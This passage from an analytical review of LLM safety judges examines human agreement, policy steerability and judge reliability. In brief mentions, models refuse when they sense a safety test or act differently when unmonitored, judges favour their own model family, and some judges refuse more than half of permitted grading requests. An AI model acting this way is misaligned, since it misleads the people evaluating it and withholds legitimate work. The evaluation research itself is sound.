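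That example is extreme. Mistral Small matched only 6% of decisions when the assumed share was zero, so it probably called nearly everything toxic and did well once the assumed share was high enough for nearly everything to count as toxic. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the study, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It reports that standard validation can select a judge up to 31% worse than the one the recommended method selects.

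### Several qualities in one number

A first-time novelist asks whether a manuscript is ready to send to agents, and it isn't. One reply lists the faults accurately but coldly. Another is warm and encouraging but hides how much work remains. A judge model might give both a 3 out of 5, the first for lacking kindness and the second for lacking candour. If it gives one of them a 4, that score implies a weighting of candour against kindness that the developer may never have chosen.

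Human labels often merge qualities in the same way. The overall label in DICES combines 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. A single "yes" is enough to label a conversation unsafe, so one that promotes a brand can get the same label as one that helps someone cause serious injury.

Scoring each quality separately solves this only if the judge keeps the qualities apart. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which judges confused criteria as different as fluency and relevance, and relied on their own interpretations over the definitions in the prompt. Measurement theorists would call this poor discriminant validity. Developers can test for it by rewriting the cold reply to the novelist in a warmer tone, with every criticism intact. This should raise the kindness score and leave the candour score unchanged. If that happened consistently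 across many pairs of replies, the objection would apply only to the overall score. Someone choosing one model to release would still have to weigh the qualities against each other, but could do so openly.

### What one response can show

A model might refuse to explain how to get into a locked car because it assessed the risk of theft, because it habitually refuses anything about locks, or because it saw signs that the request was a safety test. The wording could be identical in all three cases, and a judge that sees only the response would then have to score them the same. The reason for the refusal would matter if a parent wrote that a child was trapped inside.

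Honesty is especially hard to judge from one response. A false statement may be an error or a deception, depending on what information the model had. To tell them apart, the judge needs outside evidence, such as the model's answer to the same question in a neutral setting.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, make a related point about models that process both images and text. They studied harm that arises only from the combination of a picture and a caption. A small classifier that used Qwen3.5's internal activity identified the right category, including this kind of harm, with 88% accuracy. But when the team removed the picture, the average probability the classifier gave to such harm hardly changed, from 0.81 to 0.82. Its accurate verdicts seem to have come from the text alone. Classifying harm is far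 from finding a motive, but the result shows that a correct label can rest on the wrong cue.

Like judge models, people can't see a model's motives, but often they don't need to. For example, they can judge whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon from the response alone. But a developer can't conclude that a model is harmless just because the responses tested were harmless, partly because those responses are only a sample. If 300 responses to randomly drawn prompts contain no violations, and the judge was right every time, the developer can be 95% confident that the violation rate on such prompts is below 1%. The result sets no limit on the rate for other kinds of prompt.

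A researcher could test how well scores reflect a model's disposition by scoring the model in one setting and then checking its behaviour in others, such as with reworded requests or hints that nobody is monitoring it. If the scores predicted the later behaviour well, they would be good evidence of a disposition, though the motive behind it might still be unknown.

### Blind spots that the judge shares

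Judge models learn from much of the same text as the models they grade. If outdated first-aid advice appears on thousands of web pages, the graded model may repeat it and the judge may approve it. Human raters have blind spots too, but they didn't acquire them from the same training data.

If a judge shares blind spots with the model it scores, the effect on the score could be large. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and a judge normally misses one in ten harmful answers. Ignoring false positives, the judge would report a rate of 9%. If it shares so many of the model's blind spots that it misses half of the harmful answers, it would report 5%.

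Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that judges favour responses from their own model family. They also describe "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model because it was trained on data from a model related to the judge. This evidence makes it more plausible that a judge misses the same errors as the model it scores, but doesn't establish it, since a judge can favour a familiar style and still detect a dangerous error. Detecting an error may also be easier than avoiding it, and a rubric can direct the judge to a risk that the original answer left out.

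This is probably the easiest of the arguments to test. Researchers could collect harmful responses from the judge's own family and from unrelated models, match them for difficulty and compare how many the judge misses. Equal miss rates would count against the argument. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) proposes a similar measure for panels of judges, the correlation between their errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two frontier models also missed nearly all of the ten cases that the safety judge confidently missed. This hints at such a correlation, but the sample is small and the cases may simply have been hard. Comparing the judge with human labels cannot reveal a blind spot that the human raters share.

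### Narrow criteria and rankings

Much of this argument concerns broad criteria, but *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) used a narrow one. In each scenario, Claude Opus 4.8 recorded whether a model's response favoured the candidate from a privileged group, the candidate from a marginalised group, or neither. A human annotator who couldn't see Claude's labels agreed with them on 711 of 720 responses (kappa 0.978). This is impressive agreement, even with only one annotator, but the task required little interpretation and hardly involved judging values or motives.

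However, the label doesn't show whether favouring that candidate was wrong. The researcher has to decide that, and also whether a set of narrow questions covers everything that matters. Narrowing a criterion also fails if the narrower questions are still matters of opinion, as the DICES raters' disagreement over 16 fairly specific questions suggests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were fairly consistent with themselves but disagreed with each other, particularly on interpretive criteria such as safety and cultural sensitivity. It concludes that LLM judges may be better suited to detecting clear, surface-level signals.

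As the trivia results showed, a flawed judge can still be good enough for comparing models. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) checked two judges of gender bias on 100 stories. They matched the majority of four human annotators 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge and the criterion, and the paper defends using them for relative comparisons. That is reasonable if the judge makes similar errors on every model. If two models have true violation rates of 10% and 20%, a judge that misses 30% of violations from both will report 7% and 14%, which preserves the order. But if it misses 70% of the second model's violations, perhaps because the judge and that model are related, it will report 7% and 6%, and the worse model will look better. A developer needs human labels for each model separately to tell which case applies, because a pooled sample can hide the difference.

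## Comparisons with human verdicts on ethics and rights

As with the MT-Bench votes, a judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same items. Several studies from 2026 compare judges or other models with people, and people with each other, on ethics, rights or how chatbots treat their users.

### Unhealthy attachment to chatbots

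In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models against a written code meant to keep chatbots from encouraging unhealthy attachment. A response breaks the code if, for example, it flatters the user unprompted, claims to have a personal life or presents itself as a substitute for human company. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses against one requirement at a time.

To check the judge, Opus, six members of the research group labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one. Opus agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

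A second, larger check gave less favourable results. Six annotators labelled 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine requirements, and the team compared three judges' verdicts with the annotators' labels.

| | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with people | 82.2% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with people | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 with people | 71.7% | 0.44 |

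All three judges did worse than in the first check, where Gemini had reached 86.7% and GPT-5.4 81.1%. The first sample contained few examples of some requirements, so giving each requirement equal weight may have brought in more of the hard cases.

The hardest requirement was flattery, where the judge has to decide whether praise goes beyond what the user's message deserves. People agreed with each other on 90% of these responses, while Opus agreed with them on 70% and the other two judges on 65%. But Opus agreed with people more often (92.5%) than people agreed with each other (85%) on whether a response expresses emotions as if the model had them. Each requirement had only 20 responses, so any of these figures could easily be off by ten points.

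The judges agreed with each other about flattery much more than they agreed with people. Opus and Gemini had a kappa of 0.82 on that requirement across the whole benchmark, but their kappas with people in the small sample were 0.44 and 0.33, respectively. A developer who compared only the two judges would have concluded that flattery was among the easiest requirements to judge.

Opus also had an advantage because the team revised the rubrics until its verdicts matched the team's own reading of each requirement, and the annotators came from the same group. This is a sensible way to build a measure, and the second check used new responses, but the result applies only to Opus with these rubrics. GPT-5.4 may have scored lower only because the wording was tuned for Opus.

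Changing the judge affected the violation rates much more than the rankings. Any two judges' rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96, but Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.5% of its checks with Opus 4.6 as the judge and 41.2% with GPT-5.4.

Some of that gap may be self-preference. Opus was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, and the difference was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models. Part of this isn't specific to Anthropic, because the two judges also differed more on other companies' models that had few violations. After accounting for this, a difference of about four points remains for the Claude Opus models. There are too few human labels for those models' responses to tell whether Opus was too lenient or GPT-5.4 too strict.

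### Near misses on a five-point scale

People agree less often when they have more than two options, and researchers then have to decide how much credit to give ratings that are close but not identical. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for their views on scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for instance during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. GPT-4.1 scored each written answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

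Two people scored 100 of the answers. They gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. GPT-4.1's score differed from either person's by two or more points on only four answers.

The kappa understates how closely the raters agreed. It seems to treat a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, although the line between conditional and strong endorsement is easy to dispute. Agreement within one point, however, is a lenient test. Two raters scoring at random on the five-point scale would pass it 52% of the time. A judge could also pass it while scoring most answers a point too high, which would raise every model's average.

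That possibility affects one of the study's findings. Four people gave verdicts on 20 of the scenarios. When the models picked a number themselves, none differed significantly from the people. When GPT-4.1 scored the models' written answers, nine of the eleven models differed significantly, and most of those endorsed the restrictions more than people had. The models may really endorse restrictions more when they write at length, or GPT-4.1 may read qualified answers as stronger endorsements than a person would. Comparing GPT-4.1's average score with the two raters' averages on the 100 answers would help to separate these explanations.

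### Responses that partly respect a right

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two team members, who had also written the questions, divided the 4,496 responses between them and labelled each one as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the Declaration, or as not applicable.

Each annotator then labelled 135 responses from the other's share. They agreed on 81.9% of these 270 responses, with a weighted kappa of 0.801. Under this weighting, confusing "misaligned" with "partially aligned" counts a quarter as much as confusing "misaligned" with "aligned". If the three labels were equally common, 81.9% agreement would give an unweighted kappa of about 0.73.

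Four judges then labelled the responses as aligned or misaligned under three prompts. The first contained only a request for a verdict, the second listed principles from the Declaration, and the third added four worked examples. The results below are for the second prompt and were calculated from the published counts. Only the last column includes the partially aligned responses.

| Judge | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Agreement | Kappa | Partially aligned responses called misaligned |
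|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 89% | 89% | 0.76 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 88% | 0.73 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% | 93% | 89% | 0.74 | 47% |
| Fanar (Qatar's national model) | 26% | 99% | 85% | 0.34 | 9% |

The first three did well, especially for inexpensive models that wrote no explanation before their verdict. Fanar also had fairly high agreement, at 85%, but it caught only about a quarter of the misaligned responses. Its safety filter also rejected a third of the requests, disproportionately those containing misaligned responses. Claude Sonnet 4, which Samway and colleagues first tried as their judge, similarly refused more than half the time.

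The best judges' 88% to 89% is higher than the 81.9% agreement between the two annotators, but the comparison is unfair to the annotators because their figure includes the partially aligned responses, which were often the hardest to label, and the judges' figure excludes them. When the judges had to label 711 of these responses as either aligned or not aligned, they disagreed widely even with the same prompt, as the last column shows. Adding examples brought the judges closer together but didn't change their order from strictest to most lenient.

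The study found little sign of self-preference. Judges were about as accurate on responses from their own model family as on others, with a difference of one to three points on the paper's accuracy measure. GPT-4o-mini flagged more responses from ChatGPT, a model in its own family, than human annotators did. Of the 948 ChatGPT responses that people had labelled aligned or misaligned, it flagged 208 as misaligned, while the annotators had flagged 126.

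Some of the human labels are open to dispute. One question was whether the authorities may detain someone who keeps making credible death threats but hasn't yet been violent. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini answered yes, provided that someone reviews or oversees the detention, and the annotators labelled their responses misaligned. Fanar also answered yes, without mentioning any review, but received the milder label "partially aligned". Article 9 of the Declaration forbids "arbitrary" detention, which the annotators took to rule out any detention for conduct that hasn't happened yet. A judge model that rated the three more careful answers as aligned would be marked wrong, even though many people would find its reading reasonable.

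### Impressions of a model's character

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) has the largest group of human raters. The 25 models answered 20 everyday requests five times each, and 151 paid online raters from English-speaking countries scored a sample of 300 responses. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored all 2,500 except those from its own company's models. Of the five traits rated, guardedness (refusing or adding caution) and deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement) are the closest to alignment.

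These raters agreed poorly with each other. Their intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness.

Averaging all the ratings of one model removes some of this noise. What remains limits how strongly even a perfect judge could correlate with the human averages. If $r_{HH}$ is the correlation expected between the averages of two comparable sets of human ratings, the limit is

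$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{HH}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to Contreras's figures.

| Trait | Correlation between judges and people | Reliability of the human averages ($r_{HH}$) | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

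The judges came fairly close to the limit on four of the traits, a better result than the raw correlations suggest. The exception is deference, where the 95% interval, based on only 25 models, runs from −0.21 to 0.59. The true correlation could therefore be anything from slightly negative to as high as the human ratings allow. The judges also agreed with each other least on deference. It was one of the two requirements on which Opus agreed least with people in Huang and colleagues' second check, although there it meant going along with users even when they are wrong.

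Verbosity came closest to the limit, but people and judges seem to have meant different things by it. The judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, while people's scores correlated at only 0.44. On responsiveness, the judges' scores tracked the models' descriptions of themselves (0.53) more closely than people's scores did (0.18). Contreras treats that difference as suggestive because it rests on a single test with a p-value of 0.04. It's still a reason not to validate a judge by comparing its scores with what models say about themselves.

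### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge might also reach the same moral verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using 500 short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of five areas: everyday morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and character traits. Seven models and three people from a pool of five labelled each scenario.

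In the first three areas, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. For example, when they judged an everyday action wrong, they could select any of ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.

The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of scenarios. Pairs of people agreed on 88.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is usually easier to match than an individual.

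If all three raters labelled every scenario, 88.1% agreement between pairs means that they split two to one on about 18% of scenarios. Each rater then matched the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counted towards it. A model that matches the majority 88.9% of the time could agree with an individual rater between 83% and 90% of the time, depending on how it answers the split scenarios. The models were therefore probably close to human level, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

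The paper's kappas also need adjusting before they can be compared. They are 0.85 to 0.86 between the frontier models and the majority, and 0.755 among people. The models' kappas imply chance agreement of about 22% and the people's about 51%, probably because the calculation for the models pooled the differently named labels from all five areas. With the people's chance level, the models' kappas would be 0.76 to 0.77, only slightly higher than the people's.

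Machidon and colleagues measured overlap in the reasons by dividing the number of principles both raters chose by the number at least one chose. If one rater picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promises, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. Where raters could choose only one reason, the team used simple agreement.

| | People with each other | Frontier models with each other | People with models |
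|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason for a justice verdict (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People differed from one another, as well as from the models, in the reasons they chose. On everyday morality, the overlap between people and models was 0.350, five-sixths of the overlap among people. That figure combines the frontier models with four smaller open models, so the overlap for the frontier models alone could be higher or lower. The models' similarity to one another is more striking. Three frontier judges on a panel might appear to give independent opinions while applying much the same moral emphasis.

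In the scenarios about duties, someone gives an excuse for not doing something. In one, a person asked about paying cash at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model that judged this excuse rejected it, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The totals across all such scenarios are stronger evidence of a systematic difference, because individual quirks partly cancel out. People's most common choice was "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the frontier models' was "morally wrong" (57.0%). People also cited promise-keeping far more often than the models did.

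Even this difference may be smaller than it looks. The form allowed only one main reason, which may have hidden some agreement when more than one applied. Stealing a car, for example, is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll. With five raters, one or two who habitually ticked "irrelevant" could also have shifted the totals.

The study shows that models and people can give the same label but state different reasons for it. Its relevance to judge models is less certain because the models judged short scenarios about people, not another model's responses. A safety judge usually has a rubric listing what to consider. The rubric might bring the judge's reasons closer to people's, or it might lead the judge to cite the rubric regardless of what its verdict depended on.

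Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may not have caused its verdict. People can likewise decide first and justify the decision afterwards, so the comparison is between explanations that do not reliably show how either models or people reached their verdicts.

Differences in reasoning matter most for measurement if they lead to different verdicts on new cases. Suppose someone promises a dying friend to burn a box of letters and then keeps them, without hurting anyone. A judge model whose reasons mostly concern harm might label this acceptable, while people who care about promises would object. Researchers could collect cases where such principles conflict and check whether a model's earlier reasons predict where its verdicts differ from people's. If they don't, the differences in the table would matter much less to anyone who uses only the judge's labels.

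One scenario in the study hints at such an effect. A man says he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the human raters found this reasonable, but none of the three frontier models did. The paper suggests that people accepted the publicity as a fair return for a good deal, while the models applied a more formal standard of entitlement. Raters from elsewhere might well have agreed with the models.

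### What a small group of raters can show

The five studies used very different groups of people.

| Study | Human raters | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, second check | Six members of the research group | 86.7% | 72% to 82% |
| Samway and colleagues | Two evaluators | 56% exact, 95% within one point | Within one point of both people on 96 of 100 answers |
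| Raad and colleagues | The two people who wrote the questions | 81.9% on three labels | 85% to 90% on two labels |
| Contreras | 151 online raters from English-speaking countries | Intraclass correlation of 0.18 to 0.43 | Correlation of 0.25 to 0.63 across models |
| Machidon and colleagues | Five people with a Central European background | 88.1% | 88.3% to 88.9% with the majority (frontier models) |

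Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose that each response has a correct label and that two people each find it 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 82% of responses:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

A perfect judge would agree with each human rater in 90% of cases. Under these assumptions, a judge that reaches 82% agreement is about as accurate as one person, which is often good enough to replace a single rater. But the judge's mistakes might all concern the same kind of response. Huang and colleagues' first check couldn't reveal such a weakness because it had too few examples of some requirements.

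If people agree only slightly more often than chance because the instructions are vague, a judge model can reach the same level of agreement without measuring anything useful.

Agreement among similar people is weak evidence of what anyone else would decide. Colleagues who wrote a rubric together, or two people who wrote the questions, have probably discussed the difficult cases and settled on a shared reading. Their high agreement shows that others can learn that reading, which is useful if the developer wants the judge to apply it. It doesn't show that users would accept the reading. In the DICES study, for example, the experts often disagreed with the crowd's majority.

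Contreras's larger and more varied group agreed much less, as one would expect if variety lowers agreement. But those raters also scored vaguer traits and had only two practice items, so the study can't separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the task.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a judge matches people or is slightly worse. In Huang and colleagues' first check, which used 30 responses per annotator, the judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. The annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% of 90 responses, with a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 94%. In the second check, the same judge was 4.5 points below people, a gap the first check was too small to rule out.

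## Experiments on judging against a written policy

A judge model can agree with human labels without using its rubric. If a developer's behaviour policy forbids roughly what the judge learned to reject in training, the judge will give much the same verdicts whether it applies the policy or ignores it. Ignoring the policy changes the verdicts when the policy departs from that training. For example, a newspaper may want a model to write frankly about drug use, while a children's charity may want it to avoid the subject. A judge with one fixed standard would misgrade responses for at least one of them.

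To find out which standard a judge applies, researchers hold the item fixed and change the policy. They then compare the number of verdicts that should change with the number that do.

### One question under two policies

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" The paper's ordinary policy covers five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and violence and hate. A request is unsafe only if it is a high-severity case of one of these. Resources for victims count as low severity, so the question is safe. Under a stricter version of the policy, any mention of a category is unsafe, even in a neutral request for information, so the same question is unsafe. An organisation might want the stricter rule if it sends every mention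 of self-harm to a trained person.

A judge can respond to the two policies in four ways.

| Verdict under the ordinary policy | Verdict under the stricter policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | The judge applied both policies |
| Safe | Safe | It ignored the stricter rule |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | It was too strict from the start and may not have used the new rule |
| Unsafe | Safe | It moved in the wrong direction |

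Steerability is the share of items on which the verdict changes:

$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i, s') \neq f(x_i, s)\right]$$

Here $f(x_i, s)$ is the judge's verdict on item $x_i$ under policy $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the verdict under the new policy $s'$ is different. Changes in the wrong direction count too, so Alloula and colleagues also measured accuracy. Professional annotators had recorded the category and severity of each item, so the team could work out the correct label under any version of the policy without relabeling the items.

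### Results from thirteen judges

The team tested ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three safety classifiers. The items were 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, 194 in English, and 1,000 from a public benchmark of responses to unsafe requests.

Deleting the policy from the judge's prompt changed accuracy by at most about 0.02 on any dataset. So a developer who tested one of these judges only under the ordinary policy could not tell from the judge's agreement with human labels whether it had used the policy.

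The team then changed the policy in two ways. Under one variant, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. The other variant was the stricter rule from the example. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did, and accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

Part of that shortfall may arise because the judges disagreed with the annotators fairly often even under the ordinary policy, where their balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) was 67% on the multilingual prompts. A judge that already calls the self-harm question unsafe, for example, has no verdict to change under the stricter rule. But such a judge should become more accurate under that rule, and balanced accuracy instead fell to 54%.

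Alloula and colleagues tested whether the judges simply follow unusual instructions badly. They invented a policy under which any mention of a ball sport is unsafe and everything else is safe, then had the judges apply it to 240 short texts, of which 100 were about ball sports, 40 about other sports such as swimming, and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges were more than 95% accurate, but two of the safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did significantly worse.

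The ball-sports rule also tested whether judges could set their usual standard aside. None of the multilingual prompts mentions sport, so under this rule even the hateful ones are safe. Most judges labelled them safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% wrong. Oddly, most judges could drop their safety standard for an absurd rule but not adjust it for a plausible one. Replacing the familiar categories entirely may be easier for a judge than amending them.

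Another control removed the idea of safety from the prompt. The judges sorted the same items into class 1 and class 2, using the same five categories. Changing the policy then changed more than twice as many verdicts as it did with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The items were the same, so a failure to understand them can't explain the difference. The word "unsafe" probably brings in a standard the judges learned in training, which competes with the one in the prompt.

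However, the two prompts differed in layout as well as labels. The classification prompt listed the conditions for each class under every topic, while the safety prompt left the judge to combine a severity level with a general rule. Some of the improvement may come from the clearer layout. Testing the longer layout with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would show how much.

Changing more verdicts also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. With class labels, balanced accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons under the two altered policies. The largest gain was from 57.5% to 68.1%, on the multilingual prompts with the self-harm and sexual-content rules altered. But on model responses in the same languages, under the stricter rule, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Removing the word "unsafe" is therefore worth trying, but the results need checking against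 human labels.

Judges that were steerable under one variant tended to be steerable under the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy, so choosing the judge that agrees best with people won't reliably select one that follows an unusual policy. Some resistance to new instructions may even be desirable in a filter that users try to manipulate, but it's a defect in a score meant to measure adherence to a particular policy.

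### Information the judge did not have

A judge may apply the right policy and still misread the item. The English prompts in the same study used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, close to many of the judges' training cutoffs. Annotators wrote a short explanation of each new term, and the team measured context-sensitivity by adding the explanation to the judge's prompt and counting how many verdicts changed.

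The explanations raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average, an improvement of about 10%. F1 combines missed violations and false positives in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{2 \times \text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{missed violations}}$$

With the explanations, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations taken from other prompts hardly changed performance, which suggests that the judges weren't simply reacting to extra text.

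On the multilingual prompts, explaining regional terms brought no consistent benefit, and the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of items. Most of the judges could probably interpret the terms already. Low context-sensitivity isn't a fault in itself, because a judge that can interpret a prompt without help has no need to change its verdict when given an explanation.

The judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with words that are rare in web text. Alloula and colleagues take this as a sign that new information affects judges mainly where training has not firmly settled their verdicts. Word frequency is a rough measure of how settled a verdict is, because a common word can acquire a new meaning, but the pattern resembles the one for policies.

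### Telling a new rule from a reworded one

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether judges' verdicts follow a policy's meaning and ignore its wording, because a judge that changed its verdict whenever the text changed would look highly steerable but be useless. The judges read records of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and apply a six-point policy against such things as fraud and sharing a user's data without authorisation.

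The test has three principles. A judge should keep its verdict when a rewrite preserves the policy's meaning. It should change its verdicts in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient. Any instability should occur mostly on cases where human labels differ.

For the first principle, a language model reordered sentences, substituted synonyms or moved exceptions to the front of the policy. Three annotators checked that each rewrite preserved six features of the original, including the force of its prohibitions and the default verdict. Judges sometimes change their answer when nothing has changed, so the team also ran the identical prompt three times and subtracted that background rate:

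$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

The lenient policy covered the same topics as the strict one but set a higher threshold for violations. For example, the strict policy prohibited sharing user data unless the user had explicitly authorised that exact recipient. The lenient policy prohibited sharing only if the agent had clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or if sharing caused significant harm.

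| Judge | Verdicts changed from strict to lenient policy | Changes towards "safe" | Excess changes after equivalent rewrites | Policy Invariance Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 of 141 | 3.5% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 122 of 123 | 1.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 of 118 | −0.8% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 of 70 | 7.6% | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 of 64 | 3.6% | 0.47 |

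These judges' verdicts clearly depended on what the policy said. For every judge, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, after subtracting the background rate. This contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength".

Even a cosmetic change, moving exceptions to the front of the policy, changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the background rate, which could easily alter a published violation rate. Some rewrites may not have fully preserved the policy's meaning, though. In one of the paper's examples, "private information" became "confidential data", although a home address can be private without being confidential. The same example replaced "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent".

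A changed verdict can also correct a mistake. In one case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge rated its behaviour unsafe every time under the original policy. With the exceptions moved to the front, the judge rated it safe. The second verdict looks right, although the order of the clauses shouldn't have affected it.

The Policy Invariance Score combines the three principles:

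$$\text{PIS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - 5\left(0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - R) + 0.3\,U\right)\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the excess rate of changes after equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient changes in the expected direction. $U$ is the share of all changes that occur on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite, which the paper calls unreasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol has perfect values for $\Delta$ and $R$ and a $U$ of 0.31, so its score is 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.54, which the paper calls "fragile".

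That label seems too harsh. $U$ does not correct for the background rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer on 6.3% of identical reruns, so its unreasonable changes are probably ordinary noise. $U$ also depends on the mix of items. If two-thirds of the cases are clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite are equivalent, changes scattered at random would give a $U$ of 0.40. The separate columns are more informative than the combined score.

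Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by equivalent rewrites of the first policy but the most affected with the second. Developers would therefore have to run the test on the policy they use.

These judges appear far more steerable than those in Alloula and colleagues' study, perhaps largely because of the policies they were given. The strict policy told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one told it to lean towards "safe". These instructions move the threshold on borderline cases, whereas Alloula and colleagues wanted the judge to treat neutral information as unsafe or self-harm as safe.

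Alloula and colleagues also knew from their labels how many verdicts should change, while Weng and colleagues mainly report the direction of the changes. The share of changed verdicts ranged from 32% to 70.5% for the same pair of policies on the same benchmark. If the samples were alike, those rates can't all be right, even though nearly every change went the expected way.

### Developers' own specifications

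Real behaviour policies are longer than these test policies and contain principles that conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges all of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published behaviour policy, and had them assess 5,000 responses from OpenAI models. The responses answered requests that the team had generated to force a choice between two values. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph without caveats promising that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve IT costs.

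Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. The kappas in the table were calculated from these rates, assuming that two judges agree if both flag a response or both pass it.

| Judges | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
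| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

For all three together, the paper reports a value of 0.42 for Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to more than two raters. Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged plus some extra responses, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of responses. They disagreed on 32.5%, so they often flagged different ones.

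The rule for combining judges' verdicts has a large effect on the result. On the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from each other, all five models failed the compliance check 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to flag each response, and 49.4% of the time if one judge was enough.

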